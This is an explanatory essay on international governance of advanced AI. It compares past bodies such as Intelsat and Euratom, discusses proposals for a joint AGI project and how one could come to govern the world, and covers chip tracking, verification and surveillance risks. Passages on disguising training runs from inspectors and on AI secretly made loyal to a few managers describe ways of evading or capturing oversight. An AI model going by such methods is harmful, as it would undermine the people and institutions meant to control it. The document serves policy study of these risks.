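The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) declared the minerals of the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction to be the common heritage of mankind. It set up the International Seabed Authority to act on mankind's behalf. The convention's members hold that nobody may lawfully mine there without the Authority's approval. Miners are mainly interested in potato-sized nodules that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese.

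The Authority was also supposed to mine for itself, through an arm called the Enterprise. A company applying for a site had to offer an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value, and the Authority would reserve one for the Enterprise or for developing countries. If the Enterprise could not buy mining technology on the open market, companies had to sell it theirs. Member states had to finance the Enterprise's first mine with loans and guarantees. The convention also limited production, to protect countries that mined the same metals on land, and let three-quarters of the members eventually change the system for all of them.

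President Ronald Reagan refused to sign because of these seabed provisions, and most other industrial countries also stayed out. In 1994, with the convention about to come into force without them, governments negotiated an agreement that removed most of the provisions these countries disliked. It abolished the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the duty to finance the Enterprise, and set aside the procedure for imposing a new system on a minority. The Enterprise could begin mining only through joint ventures, and the Authority's secretariat would do its work until then.

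The 1994 agreement also changed who could block decisions by the Authority's council. The council has 36 members, some of them in small groups representing particular interests, such as the largest consumers of the metals and the largest investors in seabed mining. When the council cannot reach consensus, a substantive decision needs a two-thirds majority and fails if most of any one group opposes it. Since the consumers' group has four members, three countries can stop a decision that the other 33 support. Rejecting a mining plan is harder still, because the council must approve any plan that the Authority's technical commission recommends unless two-thirds of the members, including a majority in every group, vote against it. The United States has never joined the Authority, but the rules reserve a council seat for it if it does.

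More than 160 states have joined the Authority, which has issued about thirty exploration contracts. In July 2025 its council ended another session without agreeing on rules for commercial mining, and the Enterprise had still not mined anything.

The United States has begun to bypass the International Seabed Authority. A 1980 American law lets the government license its own companies to mine the international seabed, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up those licences. Five days later The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary to mine nodules in the Pacific. The firm already held exploration rights from the Authority through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, objected that no state may exploit these minerals outside the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The American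 government holds that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas and that a treaty it never ratified cannot take that freedom away. In January 2026 the American agency in charge, NOAA, changed its rules so that companies could apply for exploration and commercial mining in one process.

The Authority has no ships to stop a mining vessel. It can investigate its own contractors, and the convention bars members from recognising anyone's title to minerals taken outside the system. Whether this ban deters a mining company depends on how many countries refuse to process or buy the metal.

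### Intelsat

Intelsat is the only one of these bodies that successfully ran a monopoly on a new technology. The United States led the world in communications satellites in the early 1960s and could have built a global system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes Intelsat as a template for a joint AGI project, explains that the United States chose an international system because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a system that served only rich countries.

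In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements under which Intelsat would own the satellites and members would own their ground stations. Members put up capital, paid for what they used and received a return. Comsat, a private company the American government had created for the purpose, managed the system.

Votes depended on expected use, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance calls within a country, which added traffic from Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico to the American total. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the agreements guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent, however many countries joined.

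The allies did have some influence. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 percent between them, so the United States also needed some European support. If the members had not agreed after sixty days, the additional share required fell to 8.5 percent for decisions on matters such as budgets, contracts and launches. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions, but could not block them if the other three sided with the United States. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

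The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. They accepted American control for the time being in exchange for a promise to renegotiate. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, which would give Europe more bargaining power later. The United States cared most about the early choices, especially the type of satellite, and was willing to give up influence afterwards.

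The new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of the votes at 40 percent regardless of use and required Comsat to hand over management by 1979. They also added an assembly in which each country had one vote, alongside the bodies with weighted voting. The interim agreements had ruled out regional systems, but members could now set up separate international systems if they first consulted Intelsat to avoid doing it significant economic harm. The assembly could make a recommendation but could not forbid a separate system.

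This duty did not protect the monopoly for long. The Soviet Union had launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971, though it stayed small. Domestic satellites began to compete in the 1970s and regional systems such as Eutelsat and Arabsat in the 1980s. The United States, which had founded the monopoly, helped to end it in 1984, when Reagan decided that private American competitors were in the national interest. Undersea fibre-optic cables took over most telephone traffic in the 1990s. Forethought adds that the end of the Cold War removed much of Washington's original reason for supporting Intelsat. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

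### Comparing the four bodies

| Body | What it owned or controlled | Who voted | What members could refuse | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority (proposed in 1946) | Uranium, thorium and all plants able to make bomb material | Left to a later charter | Very little; no veto over punishment | The Soviet Union opposed it and it never existed |
| Euratom | Legal title to plutonium and enriched uranium; sole right to sign supply contracts | National governments, unanimously on any change to ownership or supply rules | Any extension of its powers; the Agency's supply, if the Commission found it too slow or too dear | France bypassed it for years; it still operates |
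| International Seabed Authority | Rights to deep-sea minerals, on mankind's behalf | A council of 36, in which small groups can block decisions | Since 1994, financing the Enterprise or selling it technology | The Enterprise had mined nothing by 2025; the United States went around it |
| Intelsat | The satellites of a global network | Members, mostly by use; the United States had 60.1 percent at first and at most 40 percent from 1973 | From 1973, to rely on Intelsat alone | Competitors grew and it became a private company in 2001 |

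None of the three bodies that were created became tyrannical or came close. This is weak evidence that a powerful AI authority would be safe, because governments agreed only to bodies that could not do them much harm. They weakened Euratom's ownership before signing the treaty and the Enterprise's privileges before it could begin work. The only proposed body that would have had real control over something every great power wanted stalled in the Security Council.

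The bodies that did exist lost control of their resource because members and outsiders had alternatives. France could buy plutonium from Canada and Italy, a mining company could apply to the US government, and telephone companies could lay cables. A single project with a monopoly on frontier AI is meant to leave no such alternatives. If member states enforced a moratorium on everyone else, nobody could lawfully build a competitor if the project began to abuse its position. A successful moratorium would therefore remove the possibility of competition, which was the main thing that kept Intelsat harmless.

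Intelsat is one encouraging precedent, because its strongest member dominated the organisation at first and then gave up its majority on schedule, without a crisis. But that member expected its lead to shrink anyway. A country leading in AI might expect its lead to grow, particularly if it believed an intelligence explosion was coming, and would then have little reason to accept a smaller share later.

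The resources also differ in what their owner can do with them. Satellites are useful for carrying messages, and nodules for the metal they contain. Even with a stock of plutonium, the Atomic Development Authority would have needed scientists to build bombs, crews to deliver them, and officials and police in every country to enforce its orders. It would have recruited these people from rival nations, and many of them could have refused. Frontier AI can already do some of the work of scientists, analysts and administrators, and superintelligence could do nearly all of it, so its owner would need the consent of far fewer people.

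## How a joint project to build AGI could become a government

A project that owned superintelligence could end up governing the world even if its founding treaty mentioned only research. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar explain how in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). MacAskill gives this warning even though he tentatively supports a joint project of this kind.

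### What the board would control

Whoever builds AGI has to decide what it will obey. Developers usually write this down in a constitution or model specification, a document that describes how the system should behave. No document covers every situation, and somebody has to be able to amend it, so the obvious arrangement is to give the project's governing board final authority. If the AI then reliably follows the board's instructions, the board controls it and every later system the project builds.

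MacAskill and Hadshar think that if an intelligence explosion quickly turned AGI into superintelligence, the project might be able to automate more than 99 percent of the economy, build an army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. They admit this is speculative. If it happened, no other government could make the project do anything. The board might still give power back, perhaps by publishing the model weights or handing them to political leaders, but nobody could require it to.

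This could happen without a coup, even if the founders sincerely intended to create a modest research body. A year or two later, they could find that its board made the only decisions that mattered.

It is less clear who would rule. A board has final authority only while the people with access to the machines respect its decisions. If most of the data centres stood in one country, that country's government could take them over. A few managers of the training process might secretly make the AI loyal to themselves. If the AI did not reliably follow instructions, the board would not be in control. MacAskill and Hadshar treat that last outcome separately.

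### When a lead becomes uncontestable

The argument needs AI progress to be fast, to go on for long enough, and to depend on few outsiders.

The faster AI progresses, the harder it is for a rival to overcome the project's lead. If the compute needed for a given result keeps falling to a third each year, as the MIRI draft assumes, a rival whose methods are six months behind needs about 1.7 times as much, which a rich competitor could buy. MacAskill's example of an intelligence explosion is a year in which efficiency improves by five orders of magnitude. The same rival would then need about 300 times as much compute, and no rival could buy that many chips. If progress stays closer to its present pace, competitors will soon catch up, and governments will have time to pass laws or negotiate.

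Fast progress might also stop early. If the project ran out of improvements after a few months, its rivals would reach the same level a few months later. The lead would matter only if the project had done something lasting in the meantime, such as sabotaging its rivals.

The last condition is the project's independence from outsiders. If it needed Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips, the countries that supply them could demand access to the weights in return. A project whose AI could design and run its own chip factories would not have to bargain with them.

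Forethought does not estimate how likely the three conditions are to hold together. MacAskill and Hadshar say only that the evidence does not rule out an intelligence explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated. That possibility justifies preparing for one, but anyone who expects building factories and running experiments to slow AI progress should also expect a much less dramatic outcome.

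Whether an AGI project becomes a world government also depends on who runs it. A private company is the least likely to become one, because its own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company and can take it over. A single government's project has no stronger authority over it at home, though foreign countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts. An international consortium would meet the least resistance, since it would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer enemies. Supporters of a joint project therefore face a trade-off, because bringing in more countries makes it harder for one of them to become a dictatorship but also makes the project more likely to end up governing everyone else. MacAskill and Hadshar accept this trade-off because they consider autocracy much worse, and because several governments could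 oppose one that turned authoritarian.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill describes the project he would like to see and includes a draft treaty. He models it on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States dominated at first and later agreed to share.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to take part. Companies could buy shares, but only countries would vote.

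| Shareholder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 percent |
| The eight other founders together | 15 percent |
| All countries in good standing | 10 percent, half of it divided equally between countries and half by population |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23 percent, sold in stages |

Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what the AI must obey, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, although the draft treaty requires only the two-thirds vote. Countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would get seats on the board. Few countries, if any, would reach that level with their part of the reserved 10 percent, so most of the world would receive some of the profits without a seat.

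The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill wants a big lead so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments, and he would accept reaching AGI sooner in exchange. Members would agree to bar anyone on their territory from training a model with more than 10^27 FLOP unless the project approves and can verify that the model could do little to automate AI research. This threshold is a thousand times the ceiling in the MIRI agreement, so much more commercial work could continue. But a company that wanted to compete with the project would need the project's permission, and the project could move the threshold.

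Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. MacAskill worries that the American government might seize everything once AGI existed. The leaders of all the founding countries would therefore have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, and the project would, if possible, encrypt the weights and split them between the founders. The arrangement would be temporary, with a new one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

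A country outside the project would be in good standing if it had verifiably stayed below the training limit and had not attacked a member. It would get its share of the profits and be allowed to buy access to some of the models and to trade in AI products. The members would promise not to use AI to violate the country's sovereignty. They would refuse all AI-related trade with countries that were not in good standing.

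The promise about sovereignty would be the hardest to believe. Outsiders could punish a breach today, but not after the project had gained a lead that nobody could contest, which is when they would need the promise most. The promised profits have the same weakness.

MacAskill says the United States might agree to the plan because it would let the country "entrench its dominance in AI" through a monopoly that it largely controlled, while its allies shared the cost and secured its supply of chips. The allies could also press it to agree by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China. He says such threats look unlikely now, but he expects governments to behave very differently if they believe AGI is close.

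He considers an international project the most desirable of the feasible options, but says he is not confident of this. He worries that, compared with well-regulated private development, it would be very unusual, lead to bad decisions through bureaucracy, and concentrate power. He also concedes that having such a small group of founders would be unjust to most of the world's population. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the researchers do not currently plan to continue this work, so the design is more a detailed sketch than a plan anyone is promoting.

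### Why only democracies

MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition of democracies to a project that all countries govern. Their most practical reason is that a global project would require the United States to give up a lot of power, so if campaigners pushed hard for one, the US might build AGI alone. This argument is strong, but it also counts against the coalition, because the current US government rejects international control of AI in any form.

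They also argue that including everyone would achieve fairly little. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number represented by 10^8, whereas going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. Their concern is moral diversity, the range of values that would shape the future. Counting in powers of ten makes some sense for that, because the ten-millionth voter adds few new opinions. It makes much less sense for protecting people from abuse. The nine founding countries have about 760 million inhabitants, less than a tenth of humanity, and their votes would do little to protect a person in Nigeria or Indonesia.

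Their most controversial reason is that global democracy might make authoritarian rule more likely. They cite a survey of 24 countries where 64 percent of respondents thought a strong leader or the military could govern their own country well. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project, the figure was 31 percent. The gap is large, but the question was about people's own countries, and someone who wants a strong leader at home may still strongly oppose a foreign one. Governments would also cast the votes, not survey respondents. Even 31 percent is not reassuring in countries that are meant to guard against dictatorship.

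MacAskill, of Forethought, also argues for a coalition on the grounds that few leaders of democracies want to become autocrats, so the median leader of several democracies is a safer choice than any one of them. This works for decisions that need broad agreement. But on ordinary decisions, a country with 52 percent of the votes is always the median voter, so the others can't outvote it.

Excluding countries is also dangerous. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that the prospect of a world government would tempt outsiders to steal the weights, neglect safety to catch up, or attack data centres. MacAskill also lists racing or conflict with China as a drawback of his project compared with one led by the United Nations. China would have much the same reasons to refuse a minority share in an American-led project as the Soviet Union had to oppose the Baruch Plan, and it already has a large AI industry.

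The case for the coalition therefore depends mainly on what the US government would accept. Most of that case would disappear if the great powers became frightened enough of AI to consider a wider agreement.

### Spreading ownership through shares

One or more companies could also keep developing AGI themselves and sell shares to anyone in the world, including rival governments, perhaps up to 20 percent for each country. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, presents this as an improved version of the present situation. Each company's home government would set safety rules and could halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company.

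Bostrom trusts property law more than treaties. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue in American courts, whereas Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law. During the Second World War, the United States and Britain agreed to continue their full cooperation on atomic energy after victory, but in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from the technology it had helped to develop. Britain would again be a junior partner in MacAskill's coalition and could be cut off in the same way. But courts protect shareholders only as long as the government obeys them, and a government that controlled superintelligence might not. Bostrom intends his model for the period before full superintelligence and thinks fundamental changes might be necessary afterwards.

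He also argues that open investment would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8 percent of humanity. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. Share ownership worldwide scores about 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96.

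By the same method, MacAskill's design would score only about 0.6, assuming that people outside the founding countries bought all the shares on sale and that Americans, citizens of the other founding countries and everyone else each split their group's stake equally. The United States would still win every ordinary vote. The coefficient measures only how widely a project is owned, so it can miss control by a few of the owners.

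Bostrom's companies could have the same problem. In his example, ordinary shares carry one vote each, and special shares, which might go to founders, carry a thousand. Founders with one special share for every thousand ordinary shares would have as many votes as all the ordinary shareholders combined. He says that voting rights should ideally be spread widely too, but the present owners would have to agree to that. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the model would also legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors who had made AI more dangerous.

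If a single company built superintelligence under this model, its chief executive, its largest shareholders and its host government would compete for control. Forethought regards the chief executive as a serious threat, because someone the AI obeyed could start ignoring the board. Bostrom hopes the company and the government would each be strong enough to restrain the other. If several companies built it, no one would rule by default, though a fast enough intelligence explosion could still put one far ahead. Competition would also make it harder for any of them to pause for safety. Bostrom does not say whether one company or several would be better.

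### Macron's shared open model

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed a joint project without a monopoly at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He called on states that value their independence to pool their computing power and investment and build a frontier model together, according to ДУМА's *Макрон призова за алтернативен изкуствен интелект* (2026). The model would be open-source, so anyone could download and run it. According to Ya Libnan's *Macron urges world to ‘stand firm’ against ‘abuse of power by empires’* (2026), he said he did not want any country to become "the vassal of one of the great powers", by which he meant the United States and China. In June he had criticised Washington for restricting foreign access to advanced models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). The AI researcher Yann LeCun supports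 a similar project, which Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026) describes as a global consortium to train a shared frontier model.

The European projects announced since then are much smaller and belong mostly to companies. At a meeting of sixteen countries in Paris on 2 December, eight large firms presented plans that included computing infrastructure from the French developer Mistral and ASML. Thirty further projects are worth just over €3 billion in total, according to 凤凰网's *马克龙：欧洲必须参与AI竞争，不能只做中美技术的消费者* (2026). MacAskill expects a single frontier training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Macron's presidency is also nearly over, and his successor may not share his interest.

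If countries built such a model and kept it near the frontier, nobody could rule by withholding it. The board would give up its control each time it published the weights, whereas MacAskill and Hadshar say no one could force a victorious project to give up control. But Macron's plan would not stop the United States or China from pulling ahead, because it doesn't limit what others may train. Countries would also remain unequal, since one with a hundred times as many chips could run a hundred times as many copies of the same model. Nobody could recall the weights if a government or a criminal group used them for an attack.

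## AI chip monitoring as a means of surveillance

Any limit on AI training, whether set by a treaty or by a joint project's monopoly, depends on knowing how other people use their chips. Inspectors would have to get this information from chipmakers, data centres, researchers and intelligence services. They would also learn things unrelated to AI safety, some of them useful to a government that wanted to steal secrets or persecute its opponents. The risk to privacy is fairly small while inspectors watch a few thousand large buildings, but it grows quickly once they need to know what individuals are typing, studying or telling their colleagues.

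### Finding the chips

Monitoring would start with a registry that lists each advanced chip's serial number, owner and location. The authority could record new chips as they leave the few factories that make them. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police find older chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use and tips from insiders. Governments could start building the registry today, though the first version would have gaps.

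Inspectors could use the registry to see who was able to carry out a large training run. They could also see how many chips each country's armed forces were buying, and a company's rivals could work out its plans from its orders. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China would see what chips everyone else owned.

Chips can move after a sale, so the authority would also need to check where they are. It could do this by timing how long a chip takes to answer a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within a 5-millisecond round trip is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key that nobody can copy, because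 otherwise another computer in Singapore could answer for it.

This method already works on a fairly large scale. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software uses signal delays together with operating data from servers (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Signal delays show only roughly where a chip is, but the operating data are more sensitive because they could show how busy a customer's machines are.

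### Working out what the chips are doing

Satellites can show another country's data centres and power stations, but not what the computers are calculating. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that states could enforce rules about computation only if the chips' owners cooperated.

The simplest form of cooperation is a site visit, where inspectors can count the chips, seal cabinets, and install cameras and power meters to check whether the site matches its owner's declaration. Nuclear inspectors already use similar methods at nuclear facilities. Inspectors may also see cooling and networking designs that competitors would value, and security arrangements that saboteurs could exploit. The authority would keep the official records, but an inspector on loan from a government could also report what they saw to that government.

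Inspectors under the MIRI agreement would first want to know whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one, and counting the chips does not show this. They could get some idea without reading any data. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly stop to exchange results, so their power use and network traffic rise and fall together. A service that answers users' questions is busier by day than at night. But a developer could add pointless calculations to disguise the pattern. Some training also looks much like ordinary use, because the model spends most of its time producing answers and then learns from the scores they receive.

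Inspectors who could not tell from outside what a data centre's chips were being used for would want to look at the calculations themselves. They would then be monitoring people as well as sites, because users tell AI systems about their illnesses, debts and political opinions. Companies and armies also use the same systems for confidential work. Anyone who could read everything that passed through a commercial data centre could find out who had asked how to organise a strike or leave the country.

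An authority that only limits training has no need to know what people ask a model to do. If it later had to control use as well, it could hardly avoid looking at those requests. The number of sites to inspect could also grow. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to cover small sites too, even if the treaty's limits were still too high to affect home computers.

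The chips could do some of the monitoring. A chip might count its operations, block connections to a large cluster, or stop working unless it regularly received a signed permission. If it reported only totals, inspectors would learn how much computing a site had done without seeing any user's data. But a software update could make it report more, and whoever issued the permissions could switch the chip off, so some designs would divide that power between rivals. Today's chips can check that their software is genuine. Engineers have not yet built many of the features that would enforce a treaty, or tested them against a determined government.

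### Watching researchers

Chip monitoring does not reveal whether someone has found a much more efficient way to train AI, so the MIRI agreement's ban on some research depends on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services.

In an interview, an inspector might learn about a hidden project, but also about trade secrets, a researcher's money troubles, or people's political opinions. Even the list of people to interview would help a foreign intelligence service looking for recruits. Since the ban also covers teaching and publishing, inspectors would have to look into university courses and unpublished papers. In a dictatorship, the police could use a supposed breach of the research rules as an excuse to question a dissident.

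Enforcing a rule about research ideas is more intrusive than inspecting a data centre, which inspectors can do without looking into the owner's life outside it. A researcher can break such a rule at home or in a conversation with a friend, so inspectors who wanted to be sure that nobody was breaking it would have to watch people's private lives.

Whistleblowers can reveal projects that no meter would detect, and governments could set up a confidential channel for them now. Their names would be the most dangerous information the authority held. If its staff had to pass everything they learned to Washington and Beijing, they would have to tell Beijing which Chinese engineer had reported a secret Chinese project. The authority would need an exception for informants' identities, and both governments would have to trust it to use that exception honestly.

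National intelligence services would fill many of the gaps in monitoring with satellites, intercepted messages and human agents. They would keep what they collected and decide what to share, so the authority could not tell what they had left out. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that their agreement creates some openings for authoritarianism, though they think the present course creates more.

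### American spying through the UN inspections in Iraq

The United States used international weapons inspections for its own spying in Iraq in the 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Its inspectors could enter any site without notice, and Iraq had no right to refuse. Iraq accepted these terms only under an implied threat of renewed war.

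UNSCOM relied mainly on staff lent and paid by governments. It had no intelligence section, so in 1992 the UN asked its members for help. The United States lent a U-2 spy plane, and about forty other countries contributed, according to TIME. Russia sent a senior KGB officer.

In 1995 an Iraqi general, Hussein Kamel, defected and revealed that the units hiding Iraq's weapons also guarded President Saddam Hussein. Anyone who listened to their radios to find the weapons would also learn how Saddam protected himself. According to a Washington Post report of 8 January 1999, which Klevnas reproduced in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector and former US marine, asked Israel for radio scanners, and UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, approved their use in 1996. Inspectors carried them around Iraq and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for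 decoding. Ekeus said he had warned members of the Security Council in early 1997 that the search for weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam.

In March 1998 the United States took over the eavesdropping. American military intelligence agents entered Iraq as UNSCOM staff and hid automatic receivers that relayed intercepted signals by satellite to the US National Security Agency (NSA). American officials said this was safer than having inspectors carry scanners. Ritter accused the United States of wanting sole control of the intelligence.

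Whatever the motive, Washington now had that control. It gave UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy only the material it considered relevant to the weapons search. The Israelis had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA supplied only partial ones. UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to look at the raw material at the NSA's headquarters.

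After newspapers revealed the operation in January 1999, American officials confirmed it. They argued that they had been helping UNSCOM do its job and that anything else they learned was a bonus. They told TIME that the recordings could help track Saddam's guards and identify bombing targets, but had been only moderately useful.

That defence did not cover a second operation, which the Washington Post exposed on 2 March. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi sites, and in 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send the pictures to its office in Baghdad. They also hid antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders, as Springer recounts in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. They did this without UNSCOM's knowledge, to collect information unrelated to banned weapons. The White House would not comment on whether it had kept UNSCOM in the dark,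 according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

Iraq had already stopped the inspections before these revelations. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and other monitoring on 31 October. The last inspectors left shortly before American and British air strikes that December. But the scandal made it much harder to send UNSCOM back. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of being spies, and some of them were. Russia wanted to abolish UNSCOM, and within a year of the first reports the Security Council had replaced it with UNMOVIC. Iraq rejected the new terms too, and inspectors did not return until November 2002.

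UNMOVIC's rules were a direct response to the spying. The United Nations' (2000) organisational plan made most staff UN employees, who may not take instructions from any government. Governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but could not expect any in return, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, part of Britain's Iraq Inquiry report. The Mail & Guardian reported that only a quarter of the team of 270 had worked for UNSCOM and only a tenth were American. Even so, UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, said he could not rule out spies among them.

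Under the MIRI agreement, staff must tell the United States and China everything, which is contrary to the one-way rule. This is fair to those two countries, since each learns about the other and neither has to trust an intermediary. Most other countries would be closer to Iraq's position, because they would be admitting inspectors whose findings went to foreign powers. They would also have reason to worry about the monitoring equipment in their data centres if technicians from one of those powers had installed it.

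### The dispute over tracking and "kill switches"

The United States and China already distrust each other over AI chips, even without an international authority. In May 2025 members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether advanced chips abroad have been diverted. The department could choose location signals, inspections or another method. Rehman objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", so smugglers could prepare for them.

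China reacted to American proposals for chip tracking before any law required it. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, as well as claims by American experts that Nvidia already knew how to locate chips and shut them down remotely. It did not present evidence that the H20 could be located or shut down this way.

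Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, also rejected kill switches, which would let someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely. He argued that hackers would eventually find and exploit any such function. He saw no problem with optional software that the owner controls, such as the feature that lets people erase a lost phone.

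In March 2026 Nvidia's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives had privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could meet the requirements. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional. The US government could use the software for audits.

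The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill, as Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Beijing had already denounced the three bills in July, as Chow reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

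The Chip Security Act is about finding chips, and the November announcement did not mention disabling them, so neither requires a kill switch. Foster plans to go further with a bill next year under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and could not connect until someone had verified it. Whoever could refuse the licence could keep the chip from working, so this would be very close to the kill switch that Nvidia rejected.

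China did not show that the H20 had a backdoor, but its broader worry was reasonable. The tracking system now spreading comes from an American company and serves American export policy. An international authority that adopted it would have to persuade China that the United States could not secretly use it for anything else.

### Checking compliance without seeing the data

Engineers have proposed several ways to show that a developer followed a rule without revealing its data. One is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. A developer could in principle prove that a training run stayed below 10^24 FLOP while keeping the data and weights secret. But producing such a proof takes far more computing than the original calculation, so proposals for frontier AI rely mostly on special hardware.

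Harack and colleagues suggest putting simple verification devices in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have checked. During training, the developer would regularly record a fingerprint of the data and the weights, a short number that changes if anyone alters the original but does not reveal its contents. Inspectors would later choose some segments of the run at random, and the jointly checked data centre would repeat them and report only whether the results matched. If the developer had falsified 1 percent of the segments and inspectors chose 300, they would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of catching at least one falsified segment. Matching results would show that the developer had described the run honestly, but would not reveal a second run on undeclared chips, so inspectors would still need the registry.

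Some commercial chips already offer a simpler form of protection, called confidential computing. The chip encrypts the data it is working on and signs a statement of which program it is running. This is useful to a bank that trusts the chipmaker, but much less useful to China if the chipmaker is American, because the US government might force the company to hand over its signing keys or add a hidden function.

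Rivals could reduce the risk of hidden spying equipment in monitoring devices by building the devices together from a published design. They would make more than they needed, and each side would pick some at random to take apart before either installed the rest. If one side had hidden an antenna in half of the devices and the other opened ten, the chance of missing every antenna would be less than one in a thousand. UNSCOM had no such check on its camera equipment. Random checks are much less likely to catch tampering with only a few devices, and a change inside a modern chip can be very hard to see even after someone has opened the chip.

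Secrecy also makes it harder to supervise the inspectors, which Harack and colleagues call the "Who watches the watchers?" problem. If nobody outside can see what the jointly checked data centre is doing, an inspector might replace a question about the size of a training run with one about its military contents. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot, since 33 well-chosen questions can single out one person among eight billion. The parties would have to agree on the questions in advance and check the program used to ask them.

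Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They expected verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even then. They rated joint projects as already verifiable, because members normally see enough of the work to know whether anyone is misusing their contributions. A joint project might therefore need less surveillance among its members, though it would still have to monitor everyone outside to secure a monopoly.

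These methods protect data inside computers, but not a researcher's privacy in an interview, because an inspector has to hear her answer to find out what she is working on. An authority that limited only large training runs might eventually verify them without learning much else, but one that also banned research would still have to question people and record their answers.

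## Force against states that break the rules

Inspectors may discover that a country is building a forbidden AI system, but they cannot make the country stop. If sanctions fail, other countries have to use force or accept the breach. An authority could have its own troops, its council could authorise members to attack, or each member could decide for itself when to attack. The existing treaty drafts mostly leave that decision to each member. This keeps the authority weak, but it leaves small countries exposed to attack by any great power that accuses them of breaking the rules.

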